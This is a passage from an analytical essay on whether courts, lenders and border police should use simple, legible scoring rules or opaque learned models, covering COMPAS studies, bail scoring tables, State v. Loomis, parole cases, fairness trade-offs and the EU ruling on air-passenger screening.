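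In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Dressel and Farid also fitted two logistic regressions, one using the seven facts in the descriptions and the other using only age and number of previous convictions. The figures in the table come from Lin, Jung and colleagues' *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) and lecture slides from the University of Toronto.

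| Who or what predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Lay people, individually | 62% |
| Lay people, votes pooled | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Logistic regression, seven factors | 67% |
| Logistic regression, age and previous convictions | 67% |

equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably tested the two-factor model on the data used to develop it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. CORELS did equally well on records it had not seen, so that is unlikely to be the whole story. The company's demand for a test on outside data is harder to dismiss, because both short models came from Broward County's own records and might do worse elsewhere.

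The result for lay people depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues object that the participants had advantages judges lack, because they saw only relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues tested this with 645 participants. Under the original conditions they got almost the same result as the original study, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. When they asked instead about violent crime, which had a base rate of 11%, and withheld feedback, accuracy fell to 60% for people and rose to 89% for COMPAS.

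Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have scored 89%, so ranking people by risk is a better test. Lin and colleagues did this with data from a state where 9% of people returned to prison, giving participants fifteen facts about each person. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than chance. The half that a logistic regression ranked as riskiest contained 80%. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

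The same experiment also weakens the case for two-factor models. When Lin and colleagues gave their regression fifteen facts instead of five, its yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, but it ranked people by risk better. Few people in that data had more than a 50% risk, so "no" was nearly always the best guess whatever the extra facts were. An operator that acts at a lower threshold, say 20%, could still benefit from the extra facts, so two models that are equally accurate at one threshold may not be equally useful.

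### Two factors against sixty-four

A study of bail gives better evidence about complexity, because it compares a short table with a complex model. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, analysed 165,000 non-violent cases from a large American city. Judges there decided whether to release a defendant outright or set bail, and the only legal ground for bail was the risk that the defendant would miss court. To make the table, the researchers chose two factors, fitted a logistic regression to them, scaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers.

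| Age | Points | Past missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

With a cut-off of 10.5, a 28-year-old who has missed one court date scores 10 and is released, while a 23-year-old with the same history scores 12 and has to post bail.

Jung and colleagues compared this table with a random forest that used 64 features of the case and the defendant. The two performed almost identically at every release rate. They estimate that, with a cut-off of 10.5, the table would release 84% of defendants, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who missed court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. They repeated the comparison on 22 public datasets from other fields and found that simple rules were competitive in many of them.

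The bail figures are estimates, because nobody knows what a defendant would have done after a decision the judge didn't make. When the judge had followed the table, Jung and colleagues used the real outcome. Otherwise they used a statistical prediction, assuming that judges hadn't acted on relevant information missing from the records. Their checks suggested that the conclusions would hold even if this assumption were somewhat wrong.

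An algorithm fitted these points too, but experienced court staff might have written a table nearly as good without any fitting. Experts already knew that both factors mattered, and rounding the weights removes most of their precision with little apparent loss of accuracy. Jung and colleagues did not compare the fitted table with one written by hand, which would be the most relevant test for a strict ban on learned models.

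Another study of bail, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is often the main argument for machine learning in court. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that learned models could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also narrowing racial disparities. These large gains are relative to judges' decisions, and Jung and colleagues point out that the study did not consider simple rules. It therefore gives a reason not to leave bail to unaided judges, but it does not estimate how much accuracy a points table would lose compared with a learned model.

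### When a short model does cost accuracy

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, make the most direct case against requiring simple models. They imagine a regulator overseeing a lender whose aims differ from its own. The regulator can require a short model and control it completely. Alternatively, it can allow a complex model and constrain only a summary of it, for instance by fixing how the scores relate to five chosen variables. If the lender simply wants a different score from the regulator, the regulator should allow the complex model exactly when

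unexplained part of (lender's ideal score − regulator's ideal score) < unexplained part of (regulator's ideal score)

The "unexplained part" is the average squared error that remains after the best linear fit on a few variables. The left side is the disagreement the summary misses, and the right side is the accuracy lost by using a short model. Requiring a short model makes sense if the lender's aims diverge in ways that are hard to summarise, or if a short model already captures nearly everything. Rudin believes short models often do capture nearly everything, so the dispute is largely factual and can be settled task by task.

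Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 US credit card accounts to compare boosted trees that used 518 variables with a linear model that used five. Both models approved applicants with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. Switching to the linear model would be a serious loss for a lender, because it approved 63% of the people who went on to default, compared with 53% for the boosted trees. It also approved slightly fewer of those who repaid, 88% instead of 90%.

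The short model narrowed the gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants from 4.5 percentage points to 1.8. A complex model with a well-chosen constraint on its summary nearly closed the gap and still predicted better than the short model. But to set that constraint, the regulator has to work out what its ideal model would look like, which takes data and skill that many regulators lack.

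Most of the loss seems to come from discarding variables, not from using a simple formula. Average squared error was 0.093 for the boosted trees, 0.096 for a logistic regression on all 518 variables, and 0.110 for the five-variable model. A commercial credit score used on its own had an error of 0.103, so the five-variable model was a rather weak representative of simple models. Blattner and colleagues picked its variables with LASSO, a shortcut that drops the less useful ones. One of the resulting lists of five included two nearly identical flags, one for having no debt collections on record and one for having no non-medical collections. Rudin criticises shortcuts of this kind and argues that finding a good sparse model takes serious computation and knowledge of the field.

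That criticism has limits. Blattner and colleagues report that the complex models kept their advantage when they allowed ten or twenty variables. Nobody could check a regression on 518 variables by hand, so it isn't legible either. A carefully built scorecard might recover much of the difference, but for credit, it is up to defenders of scorecards to build one and test it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a more general result about selecting applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In their model, an applicant's true merit depends on their features and not on their group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high merit. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells using only some features, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average merit, as short decision trees, rule lists and models that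 drop variables do. For any such rule that lumps together people of different merit, some more complex rule does at least as well at every admission rate on both the average merit of those admitted and the share of places going to the disadvantaged group, and strictly better on both at some admission rate.

Suppose a college looks only at grades, and 20 applicants have top grades, 10 from an advantaged group and 10 from a disadvantaged one. Six of the advantaged applicants and two of the disadvantaged ones have strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a merit of 0.9 and the others 0.5. If the college fills two places at random from the 20, it can expect to admit students with an average merit of 0.66, one of them disadvantaged. If it instead ranks the two disadvantaged applicants with strong essays above the other 18, average merit rises to 0.9 and both places go to the disadvantaged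 group.

Dropping a feature can also create an incentive to discriminate against members of a disadvantaged group. In the same example, a college that can't see essays has a reason to look at group membership, because average merit is 0.74 among the advantaged applicants and 0.58 among the others. If it could see the essays, it would learn nothing more from group membership.

The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but not that the operator of a real gate would choose it. If the college read everyone's essay and picked at random from the eight strong ones, merit would rise to 0.9, but the disadvantaged group's expected share of places would fall from a half to a quarter. The rule that improved both merit and the group's share sorted people by group as well as by essay, which discrimination law often forbids. The theorem also doesn't determine how large the loss from simplicity is,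 and it assumes that true merit is known. When records are noisy, averages over smaller cells are less reliable, which is one reason short rules do well in the bail data.

### Pretrained models for tables

Rudin wrote before pretrained tabular models raised the standard that simple models have to match. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers train in advance, largely on synthetic tables. The user supplies a table of past cases, and TabPFN makes predictions for new ones without being fitted from scratch. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) reviews benchmarks and reports that combinations of decision trees were for years the strongest general-purpose methods for tables, but that TabPFN now leads on small and medium datasets.

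*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN's average score across 49 classification datasets was 0.854, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a newer version, gives its strongest variant an Elo rating of 1723, compared with 1641 for AutoGluon, which combines many models and had four hours to train. That 82-point gap corresponds to winning about 62% of the time. Elo doesn't measure the margin of victory, which may be tiny.

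These models are also harder to interpret than the ones they replace. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some orderly structure in TabPFN's internal calculations, but describes understanding of how such models work as still very limited. Its findings fall far short of an explanation that a refused applicant could check.

Interpretable methods have improved as well. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable that beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, matched XGBoost on two and fell slightly short of it on three. This counts against the strongest version of Rudin's claim, because choosing the older models must have meant losing some accuracy on most of those datasets. People can interpret the features XNNTab uses, but nobody could run the network by hand, so it isn't legible in the way a scorecard is.

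The best opaque models have therefore moved a few points ahead of boosted trees, which already had a small lead over logistic regression on the credit data. It is unclear how much of this lead carries over to gatekeeping, because the benchmarks mostly compare opaque models with each other on data from many fields, not with carefully built scorecards on bail or loan records. The lead may also depend on the size of the dataset. The version of TabPFN tested in *OmniTabBench* (2026) was designed for at most 10,000 rows and 500 features, fewer than Blattner and colleagues had. If the lead does carry over, Rudin's mandate would allow a growing number of opaque models, unless regulators decided how much accuracy to give up for legibility.

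### Images, text and code

A points table needs variables such as age or missed payments, but a photograph consists of millions of pixel values, and no short rule about those values can identify a weapon in a suitcase. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models, for example by having the model compare a new image with past cases, though people who can follow the comparison still can't do the calculation themselves.

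Some systems for images and text look simple because their last step is simple. A neural network turns each image or text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and logistic regression, an old and well-understood method, then classifies the list. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), logistic regression on the longest embeddings was right 87.2% of the time, against 85.8% for TabPFN. A regulator who looked only at the last step would miss that a network learned to produce those numbers, and that most of them have no meaning an affected person could dispute.

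Hand-written rules work for only some decisions about text and code. A rule can block a listed word or a particular command, but it can't easily catch the same threat in new words or the same damage done by other commands. This limit matters a great deal for monitors of AI agents. Without learned models, such inputs usually have to be reviewed by people or left unjudged.

### What would replace the model

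How much accuracy a bar loses also depends on who or what makes the decision instead. The bail study suggests that a court loses almost none if it replaces a random forest with a fitted points table, but it probably loses a lot if it goes back to judges working alone. In Jung and colleagues' data, some judges released over 90% of defendants and others only half. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older ones who had missed one. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes the economist Ashesh Rambachan's analysis of 758,027 New York City decisions. He found that at least 32% of judges decided in ways inconsistent with maximising expected utility, meaning that no consistent weighing of the risks of release against the harms of jail would explain their choices.

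Judges may already be following short rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modeled UK bail decisions with small decision trees that used only a few cues. If so, the choice is partly about whether to replace judges' untested, unwritten rules with a tested, written one.

Unlike a model, a person can use facts missing from the database. For instance, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, according to Rudin, who suspects many judges don't know this. A judge using a legible score can see what it leaves out and adjust for it, while a judge using an opaque one may count the same fact twice or not at all. Legibility can therefore improve accuracy as well as fairness, and tests that compare models on a fixed dataset can't measure this benefit.

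Those tests also leave out how judges respond to a score. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation shielding judges from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A more accurate model might therefore lead to worse decisions than a less accurate one if judges defer to it in cases where they have relevant information missing from its inputs.

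## The right to contest a score, and sentencing tools

A defendant normally has a right to challenge the information a judge uses at sentencing. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), put that right in doubt by keeping the formula secret. The best-known ruling on this problem is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's highest court decided in 2016.

### What the court decided in Loomis

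Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any role in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the other three charges. The judge also received a background report with a COMPAS chart that rated Loomis a high risk for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

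The report warned that risk scores are not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison, according to *Code of Silence*, a 2017 Washington Monthly article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler.

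On appeal, Loomis argued on three grounds that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. One was that he could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounts in *State v. Loomis* (2016). He cited *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and his answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him before (12), so he could dispute a wrong answer or argue from other facts that the score was mistaken.

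He also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence and that COMPAS predicts how groups behave. The court accepted that description of COMPAS and noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court thought this would raise a due process problem if the score determined the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it along with other facts.

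Loomis's last ground was gender. He thought COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the court approved the use of gender without knowing how COMPAS used it, then required the defendant to prove reliance on a factor in a secret formula.

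The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS, within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and every background report with COMPAS scores must include a written warning that

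- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin;
- its developers made it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

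Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

### Considered, but not determinative

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell the difference. The trial judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. But a judge who had relied on the score could say the same, and might sincerely believe it.

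The word "determinative" in the rule is also ambiguous. If it means that the decision would have been different without the score, then a score that is never determinative never changes a decision, and there is little point in showing it to judges. If it means that the score was enough by itself, the rule stops only a judge who ignores everything else, and almost any criminal file contains some other fact the judge can cite. Shanklin and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the "principal reasons" on a credit denial notice.

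Since the early 2000s, judges in Virginia have received risk scores for people convicted of certain non-violent felonies, along with a recommendation to keep those who score below a cut-off out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise nearly alike, so the recommendation must have determined whether at least six in every hundred people near the cut-off were locked up. Nobody can tell which people these were, and their judges could probably all have named other factors that supported the sentence.

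A state can therefore measure how much weight its judges give to a score across thousands of cases, but *Loomis* requires an appeal court to do so in a single case, which it cannot. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. If a judge cites the score only when it supports a decision already made, the written reasons reveal little about its influence.

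### What it takes to contest a score

The court answered the secrecy objection by saying that Loomis could check his inputs. The case of Glenn Rodríguez, which Wexler describes in Washington Monthly, shows why that may not be enough. Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his role in an armed robbery in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, had a job waiting, and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016, New York's parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

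Rodríguez found that the evaluator had wrongly ticked "yes" for question 19 on the form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Because the weights were secret, Rodríguez could not tell whether the error mattered. To find out, he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers as Rodríguez except on question 19. Another had his "yes" on that question changed to "no" while his other answers stayed the same, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

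Few prisoners could repeat that detective work, and it didn't show whether question 19 deserved so much weight. To argue about that, Rodríguez would have needed validation data showing whether people with a "yes" misbehaved more than people with similar histories and a "no". Because the question asks for an opinion, he would also have wanted to know whether two evaluators would give the same answer. A 2007 California study, quoted by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, found "no sound evidence" that different evaluators rated COMPAS consistently. A later California study called COMPAS reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard for accuracy.

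The error was not corrected even after it was proved. The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change before the prisoner's next hearing, but no new assessment followed, and he went before the board in January 2017 with the same score. The commissioners questioned him about the crime, remarked that he had been 16 at the time and was still young, and released him.

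To contest a score, a person needs the inputs, the weights, the validation data and someone with the power to make a correction. A legible scorecard supplies the weights and makes the inputs easier to check, but it doesn't provide the validation data or someone who can make the correction. If New York had published COMPAS as a hand-written table of points, Rodríguez wouldn't have had to work out how it scored him, but he would still have had to wait for someone to change the answer.

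### Secrecy and complexity

Neither case depended on machine learning, which COMPAS does not use, according to Rudin. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that the COMPAS documentation describes a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from a questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues object to both its secrecy and its length, but it was the secrecy that stopped anyone from checking the formula.

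Researchers tried to check the score's formula from outside, using the Florida records. The documentation implies that the score falls in a straight line with age. If so, the lowest scores at each age should also lie on a straight line, but they follow a line that bends at about 33 and again at about 50. The researchers also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether these scores came from typing errors, missing records or the formula itself. Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company could confirm, and it would have been unnecessary if they had had the formula.

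Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for decisions about bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it adds up weighted factors from a person's age and criminal history, and its developers calculated the weights from past data. That makes it a learned model by any reasonable definition, but the developers publish how it works. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in Utah get a printout with all nine inputs and the events in the person's record behind them. A defendant can contest a PSA score far more easily than a COMPAS score, so a ban on learned models would remove the more contestable of the two.

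Companies reply that disclosure would let competitors copy their work. Wexler proposes a protective order, which would let the defence examine the formula but not pass it on. Courts already use such orders in commercial disputes, and one court ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its recipe. The makers of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, give defendants access to its code on these terms and claim 54% of the US market. The maker of its main rival, TrueAllele, has told courts that disclosure could ruin him. When a judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its own DNA program, defence experts soon found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

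Disclosure would have solved most of the problem with COMPAS, but it would do little for a defendant rated by a large neural network. The right to contest a score therefore supports barring both secret models and models that people can't interpret. In sentencing and bail, barring the second kind would sacrifice little accuracy, because short tables predict about as well as longer models. Disclosure has still been slow. In 2023 the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the secrecy of the COMPAS version that New York's parole board uses (Fordham Law News, *Times Union*, 2023).

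### Why a fair score can have unequal error rates

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County and reported that black defendants were "far more likely than white defendants" to be wrongly rated as higher risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, a property called calibration. Both claims can be true because ProPublica compared error rates, which can differ between groups even when scores are calibrated.

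Suppose a score sorts two groups of 1,000 people into high and low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with high scores | 500 | 250 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

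The score is perfectly calibrated, since a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. But a person in group A who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get a high score as such a person in group B. The reason follows from the formula for the share of a gate's blocks that are correct. Call that share p and solve for the false positive rate:

f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − p) / p] × (1 − m)

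If p and the false negative rate m are the same for both groups, the false positive rate f must be higher in the group with the higher base rate b, unless the gate never stops a harmless case. A court could equalise the false positive rates here by releasing about 286 of the 500 high scorers in group A while holding every high scorer in group B, but it would then be treating people with the same risk differently because of their group.

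Replacing learned models with a judge's intuition or with hand-written rules, such as "hold anyone with two previous arrests", would not remove the conflict. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A written rule does make it easier to see which factor causes the difference between groups and to argue about whether to keep it. The base rates may also be misleading, since police may arrest one group more readily than the other for the same conduct.

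### What judges do with the scores

A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail cases. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson's explanation was that "Judges were going back to their prior ways". Comparing release rates before and after the change cannot rule out other causes, but Albright's later work in Kentucky found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases, which suggests that the tool had some influence.

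In Virginia, the scores shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones, but did not reduce it overall. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for a risk assessment with those who were not, before and after the state introduced it. The net effect on imprisonment for non-violent offenders was close to zero. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the right people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

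Part of the explanation is that judges disagreed with young defendants' scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. Studies comparing judges with algorithms may therefore overstate how many mistakes judges make, because a decision that looks like a prediction error can reflect a different aim.

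Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across the state, although they could not exclude a moderate one. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, both because black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. This difference in leniency came from the judges' discretion, which *Loomis* relies on as a safeguard.

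The best evidence on bail is a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court officials who set bail saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results, which show that officials shifted modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they didn't. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

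Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. The other is that bail itself may have little effect, since by their estimate only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the decision. If the second is right, no predictor could have improved outcomes much, whether it was learned, hand-written or human.

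In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data from the same trial to compare officials' decisions with and without the PSA, and with the PSA's recommendations alone. They could not know what people given cash bail would have done without bail, but because hearings were randomly assigned to include the PSA, they could estimate how much it changed officials' error rates. They found no significant difference. Following the PSA's recommendation every time would have done worse than the officials for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

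This is in tension with the finding of Jung and colleagues that a two-factor table would beat judges in another city. The places, tools and methods all differ, so neither result refutes the other. A learned model also produces only the PSA's scores, which a framework written by people and adapted to local policy then converts into advice on bail. Some of the excess harshness may come from that framework.

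In Utah the PSA had the opposite effect. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from another randomised trial, in which judges decided on paper without a hearing. Judges released people without cash bail in about 18% of cases when they did not see the PSA, and in about 24% when they did. The PSA recommended release in nearly two-thirds of cases, so judges overrode most of those recommendations. Imai and colleagues show that whether the shift was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does.

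Together, the trials and the Virginia study make it hard to argue that courts need these scores for public safety. But they don't show that scores are harmless where officials have to follow them, because officials in every place studied could overrule them.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

Some scholars think people have a right to the reasons for a decision even when it is accurate. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that government agencies had handed decisions to software without the notice and hearings that due process requires. She wanted systems to record the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer. Many of the failures she described came from benefits software that misapplied rules people had written, so her argument does not depend on the software being a learned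 model. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on what people need to look after their own interests. Someone who doesn't know an institution's rules can't plan around them or object when the institution gets their case wrong.

Opponents question whether human decisions are better. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finds no convincing basis for a general right to one and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), argue that US law requires agencies to give adequate reasons for a result, not a complete account of how they reached it, and that agencies can meet this requirement by explaining what an algorithm is for and how it was tested. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) accuse critics of a double standard, since judges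 explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims that may be rationalisations, and nobody can inspect the underlying brain processes.

Human judgment can also be hard to contest. Nobody could verify the trial judge's statement that COMPAS made no difference to Loomis's sentence. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, reviewed parole interviews in New York and found that in 40% of them the board based its refusal at least partly on ill-defined concerns about public safety. In 90% it relied at least partly on the original crime, which no prisoner can change.

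Still, the double-standard objection is a better reply to people who demand reasons than to people who demand a hearing. Rodríguez's score was wrong in January 2017, and the commissioners released him because they could listen to him and weigh things the form did not cover. No fixed formula can do that, however legible it is. People may do it badly or unfairly, as the racial pattern in Virginia shows, but their ability to do it at all is a reason to give someone real power to depart from the score. That reason applies just as much when the score comes from a hand-written table.

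### Recent laws on algorithms in criminal justice

The Virginia Code (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and prohibits making any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools that may be biased and lack transparency, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

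The law covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that produces recommendations or predictions, so it applies whether or not the criteria were learned. The version the state's House of Delegates passed said a tool's output could not be the "sole basis" for a decision, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2025). The final text dropped that phrase and requires only that an official make the decision. An official who always follows the score could claim to meet that requirement. The law lets people raise any challenge "permitted by law" but gives them no new right to see the weights or the validation data, so a defendant in Loomis's position would gain little from it.

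Under a new Louisiana law, a moderate or high score on a risk tool called TIGER is enough to deny a prisoner a parole hearing. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a 'moderate risk.'* (2025) describes how Calvin Alexander's hearing was cancelled because of his score. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, though not all would otherwise be eligible for parole. ProPublica reports that TIGER relies on factors prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts to rehabilitate themselves. No other state uses risk scores to exclude people from parole automatically. By ProPublica's count, parole hearings fell from 1,785 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 714 in the two years after, partly because of this law and other restrictions.

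The federal prison system also uses a score without discretion, though to grant a benefit. Under the First Step Act, a tool called PATTERN alone determines whether a prisoner qualifies for certain kinds of early release. *The First Step Act Constitutionalizing Prison Release Policies* examines whether due process entitles prisoners to show that facts missing from the formula call for a different result. Civil rights lawyers have raised constitutional doubts about Louisiana's law too. A prisoner there would have the same complaint if a committee had chosen TIGER's points by hand, because the law would still leave nobody on the parole board free to hear the case. The EU has banned the use of such tools to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality.

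## Criteria fixed in advance, and the screening of air passengers

Unlike a parole board, which has a file on the prisoner it is deciding about, border police have to pick a few people to examine out of the hundreds of millions who fly in and out of Europe each year, usually with no prior reason to suspect any of them. EU law requires them to set their selection criteria in advance. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* that this requirement excludes some learned models, though lawyers disagree about which ones.

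### How the screening works

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking, with the passenger's name, itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage and travelling companions. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, airlines send these records to the passenger information unit, a police unit in the country where the flight lands or takes off. The directive covers everyone on flights between the EU and other countries, and member states can extend it to flights within the EU.

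Before the passenger travels, the unit's software checks the record against databases of people and objects that police are looking for, and against "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out people the police don't yet know about. Janneke Gerards, a legal scholar, quotes the European Commission's example of such a rule in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023). The rule picks out passengers who travel on a route that drug traffickers often use, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. If either check produces a match, known as a hit, an official must review it before the unit may pass the person's data to authorities with the power to act.

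Most hits turn out to be wrong. The CJEU relied on Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 officials cleared at least five of every six people the software had flagged. That figure is a share of the people flagged, not of all harmless passengers, and it combines hits from the database checks with hits from the criteria. Because so few passengers are dangerous, even very accurate rules can produce mostly false hits.

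The court decided that these errors limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, because the system had already identified some dangerous passengers. It added that suitability depends essentially on the officials' review. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the court never said how many false hits would be too many and did not address the problem of the low base rate.

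### What the court decided

The case began when a Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. In paragraph 194, it held that the word "pre-determined" rules out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights.

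Paragraph 195 adds that if nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, the official's review may become pointless. The traveller may also lose the right to an effective remedy in court, because they could not show that the result was discriminatory.

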